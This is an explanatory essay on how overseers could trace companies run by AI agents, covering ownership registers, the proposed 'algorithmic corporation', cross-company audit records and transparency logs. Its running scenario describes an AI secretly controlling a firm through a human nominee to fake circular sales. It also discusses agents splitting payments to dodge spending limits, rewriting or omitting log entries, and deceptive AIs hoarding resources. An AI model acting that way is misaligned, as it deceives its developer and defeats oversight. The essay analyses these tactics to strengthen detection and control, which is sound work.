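In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. In August 2026 it announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners but not their American ones. According to the states challenging the change, the number of companies that must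 report has fallen from more than 32 million to under 30,000 (Land Line, *BOI reporting*, 2026). If Americans own the developer and its forty companies, the database will receive none of their names.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) reports that FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027. The states have asked the court to stop it in the meantime, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun. Pinner's *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say* (2026) reports that county attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota have also called the exemption illegal in a Washington federal court. The deletion may matter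 as much as the exemption, because an investigator may need to know who owned a company years earlier. Enron, for example, took almost four years to discover that it should have consolidated Chewco. Even if a court restores the duty to report, companies that have since closed may never file again.

The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can read them. A 2018 directive had opened them to everyone, but on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule in two cases from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to private life and data protection, and went further than the fight against money laundering strictly required. The court accepted that journalists and civil-society groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data.

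Replacement rules from 2024 give access to people who can show such an interest. These can include businesses that are about to deal with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A companion directive requires registrars to check the information they receive. The main regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It generally treats anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner, and it requires nominees to disclose whom they act for.

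### Looking for the marketing firm

If the overseers search every register they can for the developer's name, they will find the freight broker and the kitchenware importer, which the developer owns openly. The entries are correct, but they don't show that an AI runs both companies. If no human owns enough of the developer to count as a beneficial owner, a European register may list senior managers instead. An employee who signed the formation papers may appear as director of a dozen companies whose trading she has never seen. An outsider reading the register could reasonably assume that she makes the decisions.

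The marketing firm does not appear in this search because the contractor who formed it for the AI registered himself as the sole owner. He may be a nominee who should have disclosed whom he acts for, or he may be the genuine owner of a small business that does whatever its one large customer asks. In the second case, the entry is true, but the firm might still be a related party.

The overseers will do better if they start from the firms that the group trades with. Suppose the forty companies dealt with 1,200 outside businesses last year, and the AI secretly controls three of them. The available registers list an owner for 800 of the 1,200, including two of the three. The overseers compare those owners' names with the names of everyone the group has employed or paid. If the two firms' listed owners are contractors who appear in the group's payment records, the comparison finds both firms.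 If 2% of the other 798 names match by coincidence, there are also about 16 false matches. Checking all 18 matches takes a few days, which is far less work than reading 10,000 transactions a week.

This method combines two records that reveal little separately, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare evidence to trace the July attack. It will miss the third firm, whose owner is not in any register the overseers can use, and a contractor who appears nowhere in the group's own records.

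A register search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no link exists. Suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that the AI secretly controls a particular customer, and a register search would reveal the link in 30% of such cases. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 7%. An auditor who writes "no related party identified" should also record which registers she searched and what share of true links she would expect them to reveal.

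The developer can search the AI's messages for dealings with company-formation firms and ask its own banks to list every account that its staff or software can operate. The auditor can ask those banks directly. Neither can normally demand the contractor's bank file. Police or a financial regulator may be able to obtain that file, and they can also ask a provider for the identity documents it collected, sometimes with help from another country. But they would first need a reason to investigate, and three ordinary-looking payments are unlikely to be enough.

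Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network argues in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it. That person would be verified in person when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Knobel is mainly worried about companies with no human behind them, including any that a country might one day let AIs form. His rule would make hidden companies slower to create and ensure that investigators have someone to question. Investigators would still not learn from it who directs the company, because the contractor could pass the check. Digital credentials that tie an AI agent to a company might help them find out, if the agent has to present them.

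### Who should be able to look

The case for privacy starts from the fact that most companies have done nothing wrong. Findley and colleagues say that even most shell companies, by a large majority, serve legal purposes. A criminal could learn from a public entry that someone is rich, and a violent former partner could use one to trace a person through her business. Once people can download the data, it also can't be taken back. The US Treasury argues mostly about cost, and presents the exemption as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. That is an argument against collecting the information at all, whereas the European court objected only to showing it to everyone.

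Supporters of openness point out that serious crime often involves hidden ownership. In *Global Shell Games*, Sharman cites a review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption, of which 150 involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. These are only the cases that came to light, so they are weak evidence of how common abuse is among companies in general. A better argument for openness is that people outside government can notice what officials miss. Press reports helped expose both Enron and Wirecard, and a supplier may recognise a name on a register that an official would not. Under a legitimate-interest rule, a journalist can still look up a company she already suspects, but she may find it harder to browse thousands of entries for a pattern.

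The overseers need reliable entries more than public ones. If the register names the contractor and nobody has asked whom he acts for, making it public only lets more people see the same incomplete entry. The EU's approach of checked entries with limited access would probably serve the overseers better than an open register of unchecked declarations, provided that an auditor can search for her client's customers as well as her client. The new rules may not allow both.

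A developer could publish a list of the companies its AI runs and invite corrections, without waiting for the law to settle the question. It has little privacy of its own to protect in those companies. It could also require contractors to disclose any company they form or hold at the AI's request. If a supplier then got emails from the same AI on behalf of both the importer and an unlisted marketing firm, it would know that the list was missing a company, and whom to tell.

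## The algorithmic corporation: a legal form for businesses run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Anyone dealing with an A-corp could check it against a public registry, though nobody has built one yet. A developer that publishes its own list of AI-run companies chooses what to include, and the proposal would take that choice away. It adds to an older debate among lawyers about whether software can already control a company and whether the law should allow it.

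### Software in control of an ordinary company

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows businesses run by AIs. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. A founder forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company, then resigns as its only member. The software can then buy property and make contracts in the company's name, and no human inside the company can overrule it.

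Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid the problem by forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. He also thinks only one state would need to allow such companies, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Such a company would still have to obey outside regulation, and the state could sue to dissolve it.

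A developer can run forty companies without this legal form by owning them openly, appointing employees as directors and letting the AI make the decisions. The paired LLCs matter more to overseers looking for a hidden company, because tracing the owners of either LLC would lead only to the other and back, never to a human.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the paired LLCs would work and finds the prospect alarming. A company would give software an identity under which it could trade, build wealth and hide that no human was in charge. He expects such companies to be most successful at crime, since nobody can imprison a program. He therefore wants the law to prohibit algorithms from controlling companies. He also calls for direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI, disclosure of every company's beneficial owners, and automatic tracing of money across borders.

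He doubts that these changes will come in time, because governments compete to sell company registrations. A company can do business almost anywhere under the company law of the place where it formed, so a strict country mainly drives companies to register in a lenient one. Events since 2018 partly support him. Congress passed a version of the ownership-reporting bill that he thought had little chance, but the Treasury has since exempted domestic companies. Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional.

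LoPucki is concerned with companies whose software humans can no longer modify. The forty companies fall outside his definition as long as the developer can retrain the AI or switch it off. A ban written in his terms would therefore not cover them, even if the AI made all their decisions and no employee read any of them.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues begin with a different problem. After an AI causes harm, nobody may be able to tell which AI did it. In their example, set in 2030, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

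The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity attributes each AI action to a human principal. Thick identity sorts the AIs into separate, lasting actors with stable, coherent goals, so that a court can penalise the actor that did the harm.

Thin identity only helps the law hold humans liable, and the paper gives two reasons why that isn't enough. The owner may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. More importantly, a careful owner often could not have predicted what the AI would do, and watching its every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. The paper compares this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it could not deter the employee, who could have prevented the crime most easily.

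A penalty on an AI makes sense only if it changes what the AI does. Kolt doubted that money would motivate AI agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need not value money for its own sake, because an agent with any goal will try to keep the means of reaching it, whether or not it feels anything.

The Wal-Mart comparison fits a customer who hires someone else's AI better than a developer that runs its own. Wal-Mart cannot retrain an employee's character or rerun his week, but a developer can do something close to both with its AI. If the developer knows about its AI's misconduct, it has stronger tools than a fine. Penalizing the AI helps most when the developer does not know, but then someone else has to discover the harm.

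The paper explains the need for thick identity with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's misdeeds and give Betty her property before a court can take it. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one person in the second.

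### Keys, tokens and the registry

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. The owner would give a managing AI the company's private key, a secret code that produces signatures other people can check but not forge. Only acts signed with the key would count as the company's, and they would bind it. The company could not argue in its defence that a subagent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise any actor below the company.

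The managing AI could pass on part of its authority by issuing tokens, which are limited permissions that it can revoke. In the home-network example, one copy of the agent is allowed to read the settings but not change them, and another is allowed to spend up to $100. The registry would hold the public codes for checking signatures, and it could list how much each agent may spend, in which markets and until what date. A bank could then check a payment in a fraction of a second.

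In the forty-company group, the $40,000 payment to the kitchenware importer would carry the freight broker's signature. If a purchasing subagent signed it with a token limited to $10,000 per transaction, the bank would reject it. The subagent could still split the payment into smaller ones unless the token also limited the week's total. The managing AI could sign the $40,000 payment itself, because its own key would permit anything lawful. To restrain the managing AI, the developer would need a further rule, such as requiring a human signature on large payments.

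Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary use of A-corps to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, some AIs will present false credentials, and some of their trading partners will prefer not to ask for any. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs to act through registered A-corps when they take significant public actions, and require businesses to check the credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability. They also suggest a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

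This is also the basis of their reply to LoPucki, who wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to serve mainly criminals. They argue that registered companies would instead help the law control AIs and the people who use them. If companies move to lenient countries, they suggest imposing the rules at chokepoints such as access to American markets and to computing power, since a company registered in Buenos Aires, for example, would still need customers and computers.

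That answer is reasonable for AIs that trade openly, but it works less well for an AI that hides behind a person. The paper opposes new identity checks for humans who act for themselves, so the contractor who owns the marketing firm could sign its contracts as an ordinary businessman while taking all his instructions from the AI. His customers would have no credential to check and no reason to expect one. The paper acknowledges that AIs may lie about who they are, and it calls for penalties and better detection. It also promises an answer to criminals who switch identities, but its replies to objections do not return to the subject.

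### Would scarce resources make the companies police themselves?

The boldest part of the proposal is that nobody would have to work out which AIs share which goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to sort this out themselves, for the following reasons:

1. An AI needs resources to reach any goal, above all the computing power it runs on.
2. If AIs can hold resources only through A-corps, the AI that controls one has something to lose.
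3. It can lose the company's assets to a court, if the company causes harm, or to another AI that holds the key and wants something else.
4. It will therefore share full control only with AIs whose goals match its own, give the rest narrow tokens, and audit them.
5. Companies that misjudge this will run out of money and be unable to pay for computing power.

In one of the authors' illustrations, one copy of an AI has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the company's key, it might at first let the other copy only compare prices for a car to the airport, and trust it with more later. The authors argue that, over time, the surviving companies would each behave like a single actor with coherent goals. Such an actor would take precautions to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AIs inside it cared about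 the law.

Experience with real agents so far gives only weak support to the idea that they guard their resources. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend, sold metal cubes at a loss even though its instructions warned about bankruptcy. It also believed an unsupported claim about who its chief executive was, the kind of mistake that would make an A-corp lose its key. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took assignments from an agent that nobody had put in charge. However, none of these agents had lasting property of its own to protect, and the shop's results improved with newer models and better tools. The authors also rely on careless companies going out of business. Their demonstration that AIs respond to legal incentives is an online simulation that puts no company's real assets at risk.

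The threat of damages also depends on how much the company owns. Suppose a dishonest scheme would earn $150,000 and has a 20% chance of ending in a $1 million judgment. A company with more than $1 million in assets can expect to lose $200,000, so the scheme does not pay. If the AI uses a company with only $50,000 and moves the profit elsewhere first, the expected loss is $10,000. The proposal would keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form, but courts could hold owners personally liable when a company had too little capital or was used to hide fraud. Under the proposal, courts should be strict about this because new companies are so easy to create.

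Even a rich company might make more money by hiding the scheme than by giving it up. If better concealment cut the chance of a judgment from 20% to 10%, the expected loss would fall to $100,000, and the scheme would be profitable again. Damages deter an AI only as far as someone is likely to catch it, so the legal form cannot replace monitoring by the overseers.

In a related objection to Milei's offer, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues, according to Pearson, that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. The case for A-corps also assumes that an AI needs resources, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. A company with $50,000 left can lose no more than that, however large the judgment, so the threat of damages is weakest when the AI is closest to bankruptcy.

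### One owner, forty companies

The argument is weaker for a group like the developer's, because failure removes a bad company only if nobody rescues it. Suppose the importer has $100,000 and loses $20,000 a month. On its own, it would fail after five months. If the other 39 companies together earn $500,000 a month, the group's lender can cover the loss indefinitely with 4% of their earnings. The cause of the losses, whether poor judgement or a hidden purpose, could then continue for years. Competition would still put pressure on the group, but much less on any one company.

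The forty companies are also like the devoted twins. If one AI runs them all towards a single goal, it loses little when a court takes what the importer has left, provided it has already moved the importer's assets to the broker. By Arbel and colleagues' own reasoning, the law should then treat the forty companies as one. They do consider whether AIs might multiply A-corps, but they expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage it, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. However, an AI doesn't need millions, since three companies were enough for the circular sales.

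An accurate registry of owners would help here, because a court could see that the developer owned all forty companies. The court could then make the whole group pay for the importer's misconduct, which would restore the threat of damages. But one company's mistake could then use up the other 39 companies' money, and limiting such losses is a main reason for having separate companies.

Common ownership also does not always mean common goals. One owner might use two AIs that work against each other, and a single AI might run companies for two owners who have never met. The registry would count the first case as one group and the second as two, so in both cases it would mislead anyone trying to find out which AIs act together.

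A coherent company would not necessarily serve its owner either. Competition favours companies that avoid waste and lawsuits, whatever they spend their profits on. The authors concede that an owner whose AI pursued private goals might take the company's assets and close it down. They also suggest that an owner might prefer to let a successful AI spend some of the money as it likes, as a kind of salary. The managing AI could pay subagents in the same way. In the forty-company group, the developer would then have allowed some payments with no business purpose. Overseers would struggle to tell these from unauthorised spending unless they came from a separate account with a fixed limit.

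The managing AI's audits of its subagents have a similar limit. It would audit them to protect its own goals, so it should catch a subagent that wastes money or steals, but the audits would not expose a deal that the managing AI wanted to hide from the developer.

### The developer behind someone else's agent

An A-corp's registration would name the company's owner, but someone else often shaped the AI. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that developers have persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence over agents that are supposed to act for users, and that this influence is hard to see. She calls these developers "shadow principals". She thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, but that it should be adapted rather than abandoned.

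Andon Labs, for example, runs the shop in San Francisco with an agent built on Anthropic's model, so a registry of A-corps would presumably list the owners of Andon Labs but not Anthropic. Under the A-corp proposal, a developer that negligently created a harmful AI would still be liable, but the victim would have to find out which model the company used.

In the forty-company group, the developer openly owns the companies and makes their AI, but its influence on the group's customers and suppliers may be hidden. Suppose the importer buys from an independent wholesaler whose purchasing and sales agents run on the same developer's model. The registry would correctly show no link between the two companies, yet the wholesaler's agents may share the importer's blind spots and confirm a mistaken invoice that a person would have questioned. To decide how much weight to give that confirmation, overseers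 would need to know which model produced it, but the proposed registry lists owners, keys and permissions, not models.

### Deceptive AIs and the loss of human power

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could give such an AI a legal way to build up money. Arbel and colleagues reply that a deceptive AI would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can monitor and confiscate assets held in registered companies more easily than hidden ones. They add that an AI with a lawful way to prosper would have less to gain from going rogue, and that many other A-corps would have reason to help stop an AI that threatened the stable legal order they profit from. Arbel and colleagues accept that the legal form cannot solve the whole problem.

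The point about confiscation is the strongest of these, as long as the AI keeps its wealth in companies the authorities know about. A-corps can be expected to restrain one another only if they are run by different AIs with different goals. Forty companies run by copies of one model provide no such check, and if that model turned against its developer, all forty might do so together.

The other objection is that successful A-corps could gradually take over much of the economy and leave humans with little power. The paper's answer is that AI will probably do a growing share of the work anyway, and without A-corps the profits may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, or let a company grow only as it earned a record of trustworthiness.

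This comparison does not help much when a developer owns the A-corps, because the profits then go to one of those few companies. LoPucki is also less confident that voters would stay in control. He points out that American companies have a constitutional right to spend on elections, and that companies run by algorithms might use that right to oppose the rules meant for them. Public ownership records would at least show whose companies were spending.

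### What the overseers would learn about the $40,000

If the developer turned all forty companies into A-corps, its overseers could answer some of their questions about the broker's payment within seconds.

| Question | What the form would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The freight broker, and the key or token that signed the payment | Which AI was using the key |
| With what authority | The token's limits, and the chain of tokens back to the main key | Whether the payment was a sensible use of that authority |
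| What the agent did | A signed transfer to the importer, which has the same owner | Whether the importer gave any advice |
| For what purpose | The words "advisory services", if they were in the signed message | Whether it was a fee, a disguised loan or a mistake |

The system deliberately identifies keys and ignores who or what is using them, so that a bank can accept a payment without deciding whether two copies of a model are the same AI. This makes trade easier, but if one AI held the keys of both the broker and the contractor's marketing firm, the registry would show two unconnected keys. The developer could find the connection in its own logs, but an outside auditor could not find it in the registry.

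A valid signature also doesn't show that a deal is honest. The managing AI would sign irregular transactions with the same keys as proper ones, so checking signatures would not help the overseers tell them apart. The checks would still expose a forged order or a subagent that had exceeded its limit, but the boards of Enron and Wirecard were fooled in other ways. Enron's board itself approved the loan guarantee for Chewco, so a digital signature on it would have been genuine.

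The form would help most with the list of related parties. If the broker, the importer and the marketing firm were all A-corps with the developer as their recorded owner, an accountant could find them in the registry and remove the $30 million of circular sales. It is less clear whether a supplier could do the same, because under the proposal a company's credential need not reveal its owner to trading partners in ordinary dealings. If the contractor owned the marketing firm, the registry would not link that firm to the group, and $10 million of false revenue would remain. Each of the three sales would have a valid signature and fall within someone's authority. The overseers would discover the circle only if they could follow the money through the marketing firm's books as well as their own.

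## Audit trails that cross from one organisation to another

The overseers would need the marketing firm's books to find the circular sales, but those books belong to another company. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and with what authority. A developer can build one inside its own systems by storing everything its agents read and write. When a deal passes to another company, the next part of the trail is in that company's records. An auditor can follow it only if the company kept those records, lets her see them, and labelled them so that she can match them to the developer's.

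### Three ways to make agents visible

The idea of designing such records for AI agents goes back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues, including Kolt, assessed three measures. An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. It could be a line in the agent's request to a bank, with a link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's user, developer and permissions. In real-time monitoring, software reads the agent's activity as it happens and can pause it, for example when the agent moves a large sum or starts many subagents. Activity logs store the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

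Monitoring can stop a bad payment only if the problem is recognisable at the time. Investigators can use logs to find a pattern that develops slowly, but usually after the money has gone. The logs also have to be kept after the agent stops running, because a user may start a second agent that carries on from the first one's memory, and an investigator would then need to join the two logs.

All three measures depend mainly on the deployer, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users. The deployer already sees everything the agent receives and produces, so it can attach the identifier, run the monitor and keep the log. Each measure is weaker when a user downloads a model and runs it on her own hardware. She can leave the identifier off, and a full log exists only if she keeps one. Nobody monitors all of the agent's activity, and a bank or shop sees only the requests that reach it.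 She could also combine models from several deployers, none of which would see enough of the activity to be concerned. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help to spot very large deployments, but a single supplier's purchasing agent would be too small to spot this way.

The developer of the forty companies is its own deployer, so it has the best possible view of its own side, but not of the agents it trades with. A wholesaler may run a downloaded model on an office computer or use an AI service that promises to keep no logs. Chan and colleagues report that cloud providers were already offering business customers such terms in 2024, and that Google's version deleted the logs after 72 hours. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. If a supplier on 72-hour terms discovered a problem that late, the logs would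 already have been deleted.

### Who can act when agents meet other companies' agents

How much a developer can do about this depends on whose agents its own agents deal with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government, and Australia's AI Safety Institute published it in August. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Reid and colleagues conclude that with each step away from singular governance, the deploying organisation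 can use fewer of the controls that would help.

For the developer, the forty companies are one organisation, though each is a separate legal entity. It can order the freight broker and the kitchenware importer to keep matching records, but it has no such power over an outside wholesaler. The table applies the three levels to five measures that would help an auditor follow a deal from one company to the next.

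| Measure | Within the forty companies | On a marketplace with agreed rules | Between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system for identifying agents | The developer sets it up | The marketplace makes it a condition of joining | Standards bodies have to write it and companies have to adopt it |
| Signed records from every participant | The developer requires them | The marketplace requires them | Each company decides, unless the law does |
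| A log that nobody can secretly alter | The developer pays an outsider to run it | The members choose an operator | Each side has to accept the other's log |
| Watching all the agents together | The developer | The marketplace operator | Banks and regulators, each seeing a part |
| A delay before a deal becomes final | The developer sets it | The marketplace holds the payment | The parties agree on it, or banks or the law impose it |

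Only the delay gives people time to act on the other four. If the developer held the largest 2% of the group's 10,000 weekly payments for a day, the ten overseers would have 200 to check, or 20 each. At five minutes per payment, each overseer would spend an hour and forty minutes a week. To catch large payments split into smaller ones, the limit would have to apply to the total the AI pays each supplier in a week. Honest suppliers whose payments were held would also wait a day longer for their money.

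Watching all the agents together matters because some schemes look harmless when each deal is examined alone. One example from Chan and colleagues is price-fixing, which takes several agents and might be visible as prices that move together. As a precedent, they cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on large traders so it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. No comparable body adds up what one AI does through many companies.

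The marketing firm is hard to place in this scheme. The overseers would treat it as an outside company whose records they cannot demand, although the developer could command the firm's agent if it knew its own AI was running the firm. Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so their framework offers little help with a contractor who lends his name to such a firm.

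### What each party would record

Companies with no prior relationship need a common format before their records can fit together. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have proposed the outline of one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write many of the internet's technical standards. The September version of their proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), gives the example of a traveller who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

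Kühlewind and Birkholz want each participant to record its own part, instead of relying on one central observer. The main kinds of record are these:

- Interaction records contain what people asked for, approved or refused, and also conversations between agents.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, how much, and until when.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or an expired permission.
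- Action records show what an agent did in another system, such as placing an order.
- Service records come from the outside company and show what arrived at its end.

Changes in authority get their own records because agents gain and lose permissions while they work. If an overseer raises a spending limit on Tuesday and lowers it again on Thursday, an auditor who sees only Friday's settings would think Wednesday's purchase broke the rules. With a record of every change, she can tell which limit applied at any moment.

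The records fit together because the agents send a small packet of information, the audit context, with each request. It contains a job number, the number of the event that led to the request, the acting agent, the person or company it acts for, and the delegation chain so far. Companies have long done something similar by copying a purchase-order number onto every delivery note and invoice. Anyone who obtains the records can group them by job number and put them in order, so no central computer has to match them.

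A company can sign each record with a secret key. The signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the record is true or that the set of records is complete. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, could have signed its note of a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. An agent can also sign records of nine purchases and leave out a tenth.

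Kühlewind and Birkholz also provide for stronger forms of vouching, which they call attestation. In the weakest form, an agent signs its own account. In the strongest, the machine that runs the agent supplies technical evidence of which software was running and in what configuration, and an outside service checks it. This evidence would fill a gap in the registry of A-corps, which would identify keys but not the AI using them. But many unrelated companies use the same few models, so an attestation that two companies ran the same model would not show that one AI controlled both.

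### Why an agent's own log is not enough

Outsiders have less reason than the developer's engineers to trust an agent's log of its own actions. Anyone who holds both the log and the signing key can replace an entry with a more favourable one and sign the whole log again, and the new version will look as valid as the old. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want a party separate from the agent to do the recording, and important records to go into a transparency log, where anyone can add entries and any removal can be noticed.

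Such logs commonly work with fingerprints. A hash function, written H, turns a record of any length into a short string of characters. If someone changes $40,000 to $41,000 in the record, the string changes completely, and there is no practical way to write a different record with the same string. For four records with fingerprints h₁ to h₄, the log combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

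R = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ).

The operator signs and publishes R, which depends on every record. Suppose the auditor has the third record and wants to check that it is in the log. She computes h₃ herself and asks the operator for h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). She then computes R from these three values and compares it with the published one. The number of values she has to ask for grows slowly, from at most 14 for a week's 10,000 transactions to at most 19 for a year's 520,000. She can check one record without seeing any of the others, so a supplier doesn't have to show all its records to every customer's auditor.

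A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the overseers and the other to the auditor. The usual defence is a witness, a separate organisation that signs each published R after checking that the new log extends the old one. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial version that the software company Traefik Labs planned to release by the end of September. According to Traefik Labs, the product sits between a company's agents and the systems they use, keeps the records with the customer, and puts fingerprints of those records in a log that separately run witnesses can check. The company, which is selling the product, also says an outsider could then challenge a rewritten history even if the operator controls both the log and its key.

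The product also records requests it refused, and overseers could learn a lot from them. If a subagent splits a payment to stay under its spending limit, the pieces look ordinary in a list of completed payments. A refused request for the full amount just before them shows that a person or agent was working around the limit.

A transparency log proves that a record existed with particular content when the log accepted it. If the freight broker's agent registers a delivery on Friday that supposedly took place on Monday, the auditor cannot tell from the log when the agent wrote the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to register important records before the records leave the system that created them, or as soon as the network allows. An auditor could measure the usual delay before registration at each company and look first at the records that took much longer.

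### One purchase through three companies

In this example, an overseer tells the kitchenware importer's agent to buy 2,000 stainless-steel saucepans for at most $15 each. The agent asks an independent sourcing agency to find them, and the agency's agent orders from a manufacturer. The pans that arrive are aluminium. All three companies follow the proposed format, and every record has the same job number.

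| No. | Kept by | Kind of record | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importer | Interaction | The overseer asks for 2,000 steel pans at up to $15 each | – |
| 2 | Importer | Authorisation transition | The agent may now spend up to $30,000, until Friday | 1 |
| 3 | Importer | Delegation | The agency's agent may order steel pans for up to $30,000 | 2 |
| 4 | Agency | Service | A request for 2,000 steel pans arrives | 3 |
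| 5 | Agency | Action | The agent orders 2,000 aluminium pans at $14 each | 4 |
| 6 | Manufacturer | Service | An order for 2,000 aluminium pans at $14 each arrives | 5 |
| 7 | Manufacturer | Action | The agent ships the pans and bills $28,000 | 6 |

The auditor compares the records on either side of each handover. Records 3 and 4 both describe steel pans, so the request reached the agency intact. Records 5 and 6 both describe aluminium pans, so the manufacturer supplied what the agency ordered. The mistake happened at the agency, between records 4 and 5. A bank statement would not have revealed the mistake, since the price was within the limit and the money went to the right company.

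The agency could try to protect itself by writing "aluminium" in record 4. The auditor would then see that records 3 and 4 disagree, but each company would have only its own record as evidence. If the importer's agent had signed the request and the agency's agent had signed a receipt for it, the importer could produce a document that only the agency's key could have signed. Companies that trade with strangers benefit from collecting such receipts at the time of the request, because a counterparty has little reason to sign one once a dispute has begun.

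Keeping this much detail is also a burden. At seven records per transaction, the forty companies would produce 70,000 a week. Software can compare them in minutes, but it will find many harmless differences, such as a rounded price or a delivery date in another time zone. If 2% of the transactions contain one, the overseers get 200 mismatches a week, or 20 each. Suppliers would share the burden, mostly for the benefit of their customers' auditors. A small manufacturer that has never had a dispute may see no reason to keep such detailed records.

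### When the agency's records are missing

Suppose that the agency went out of business or never kept records, so records 4 and 5 are unavailable. The auditor can still show that the overseer asked for steel and that the importer's delegation was for steel. She also has the manufacturer's record of an aluminium order with the same job number. Record 6 refers to record 5, so she knows that something is missing and roughly where.

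The auditor cannot tell who made the mistake. The importer's agent may have written "steel" in its own delegation record and then asked for aluminium. This is plausible because agents in the Hugging Face case disguised commands in their transcripts. The agency may also have changed the order, or the manufacturer may have recorded it wrongly. If the manufacturer kept the order with the agency's signature on it, the auditor can at least rule out the manufacturer.

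The proposal partly remedies this by letting each agent pass copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they are already using, instead of keeping the records to itself or sending them to an outside store. The importer would then have a copy of record 4 and the manufacturer a copy of record 5 when the agency disappeared. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust than an independent store, because each company runs the store that holds its own agent's records. But the agency's part of the trail would be lost only if the importer and the manufacturer both lost or changed their copies.

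The references between records reveal a gap only in the middle of a chain. No later record refers to record 7, so if the manufacturer never writes it, the chain appears to end with record 6. The auditor might notice that an order has no shipment, but she would not detect a second, private order that the agency placed by telephone, because a deal that nobody records leaves no gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design does not solve the problem of an outside company that refuses to record what happened on its side.

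Many companies will be missing from such trails for ordinary reasons. Sweeney (2026), a software engineer who commented on the proposal in May, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or a company's own login system instead of the standard method for passing on permissions. An API key is a password for software, and the company that receives one may learn nothing about who is behind the agent that used it. If 60% of businesses took part, independently of one another, 36% of purchases through two outside companies would have a complete trail, and 22% of purchases through three. The incomplete trails would probably include most of those worth investigating, since anyone with something to hide would prefer companies that keep no records.

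### What the other companies would learn

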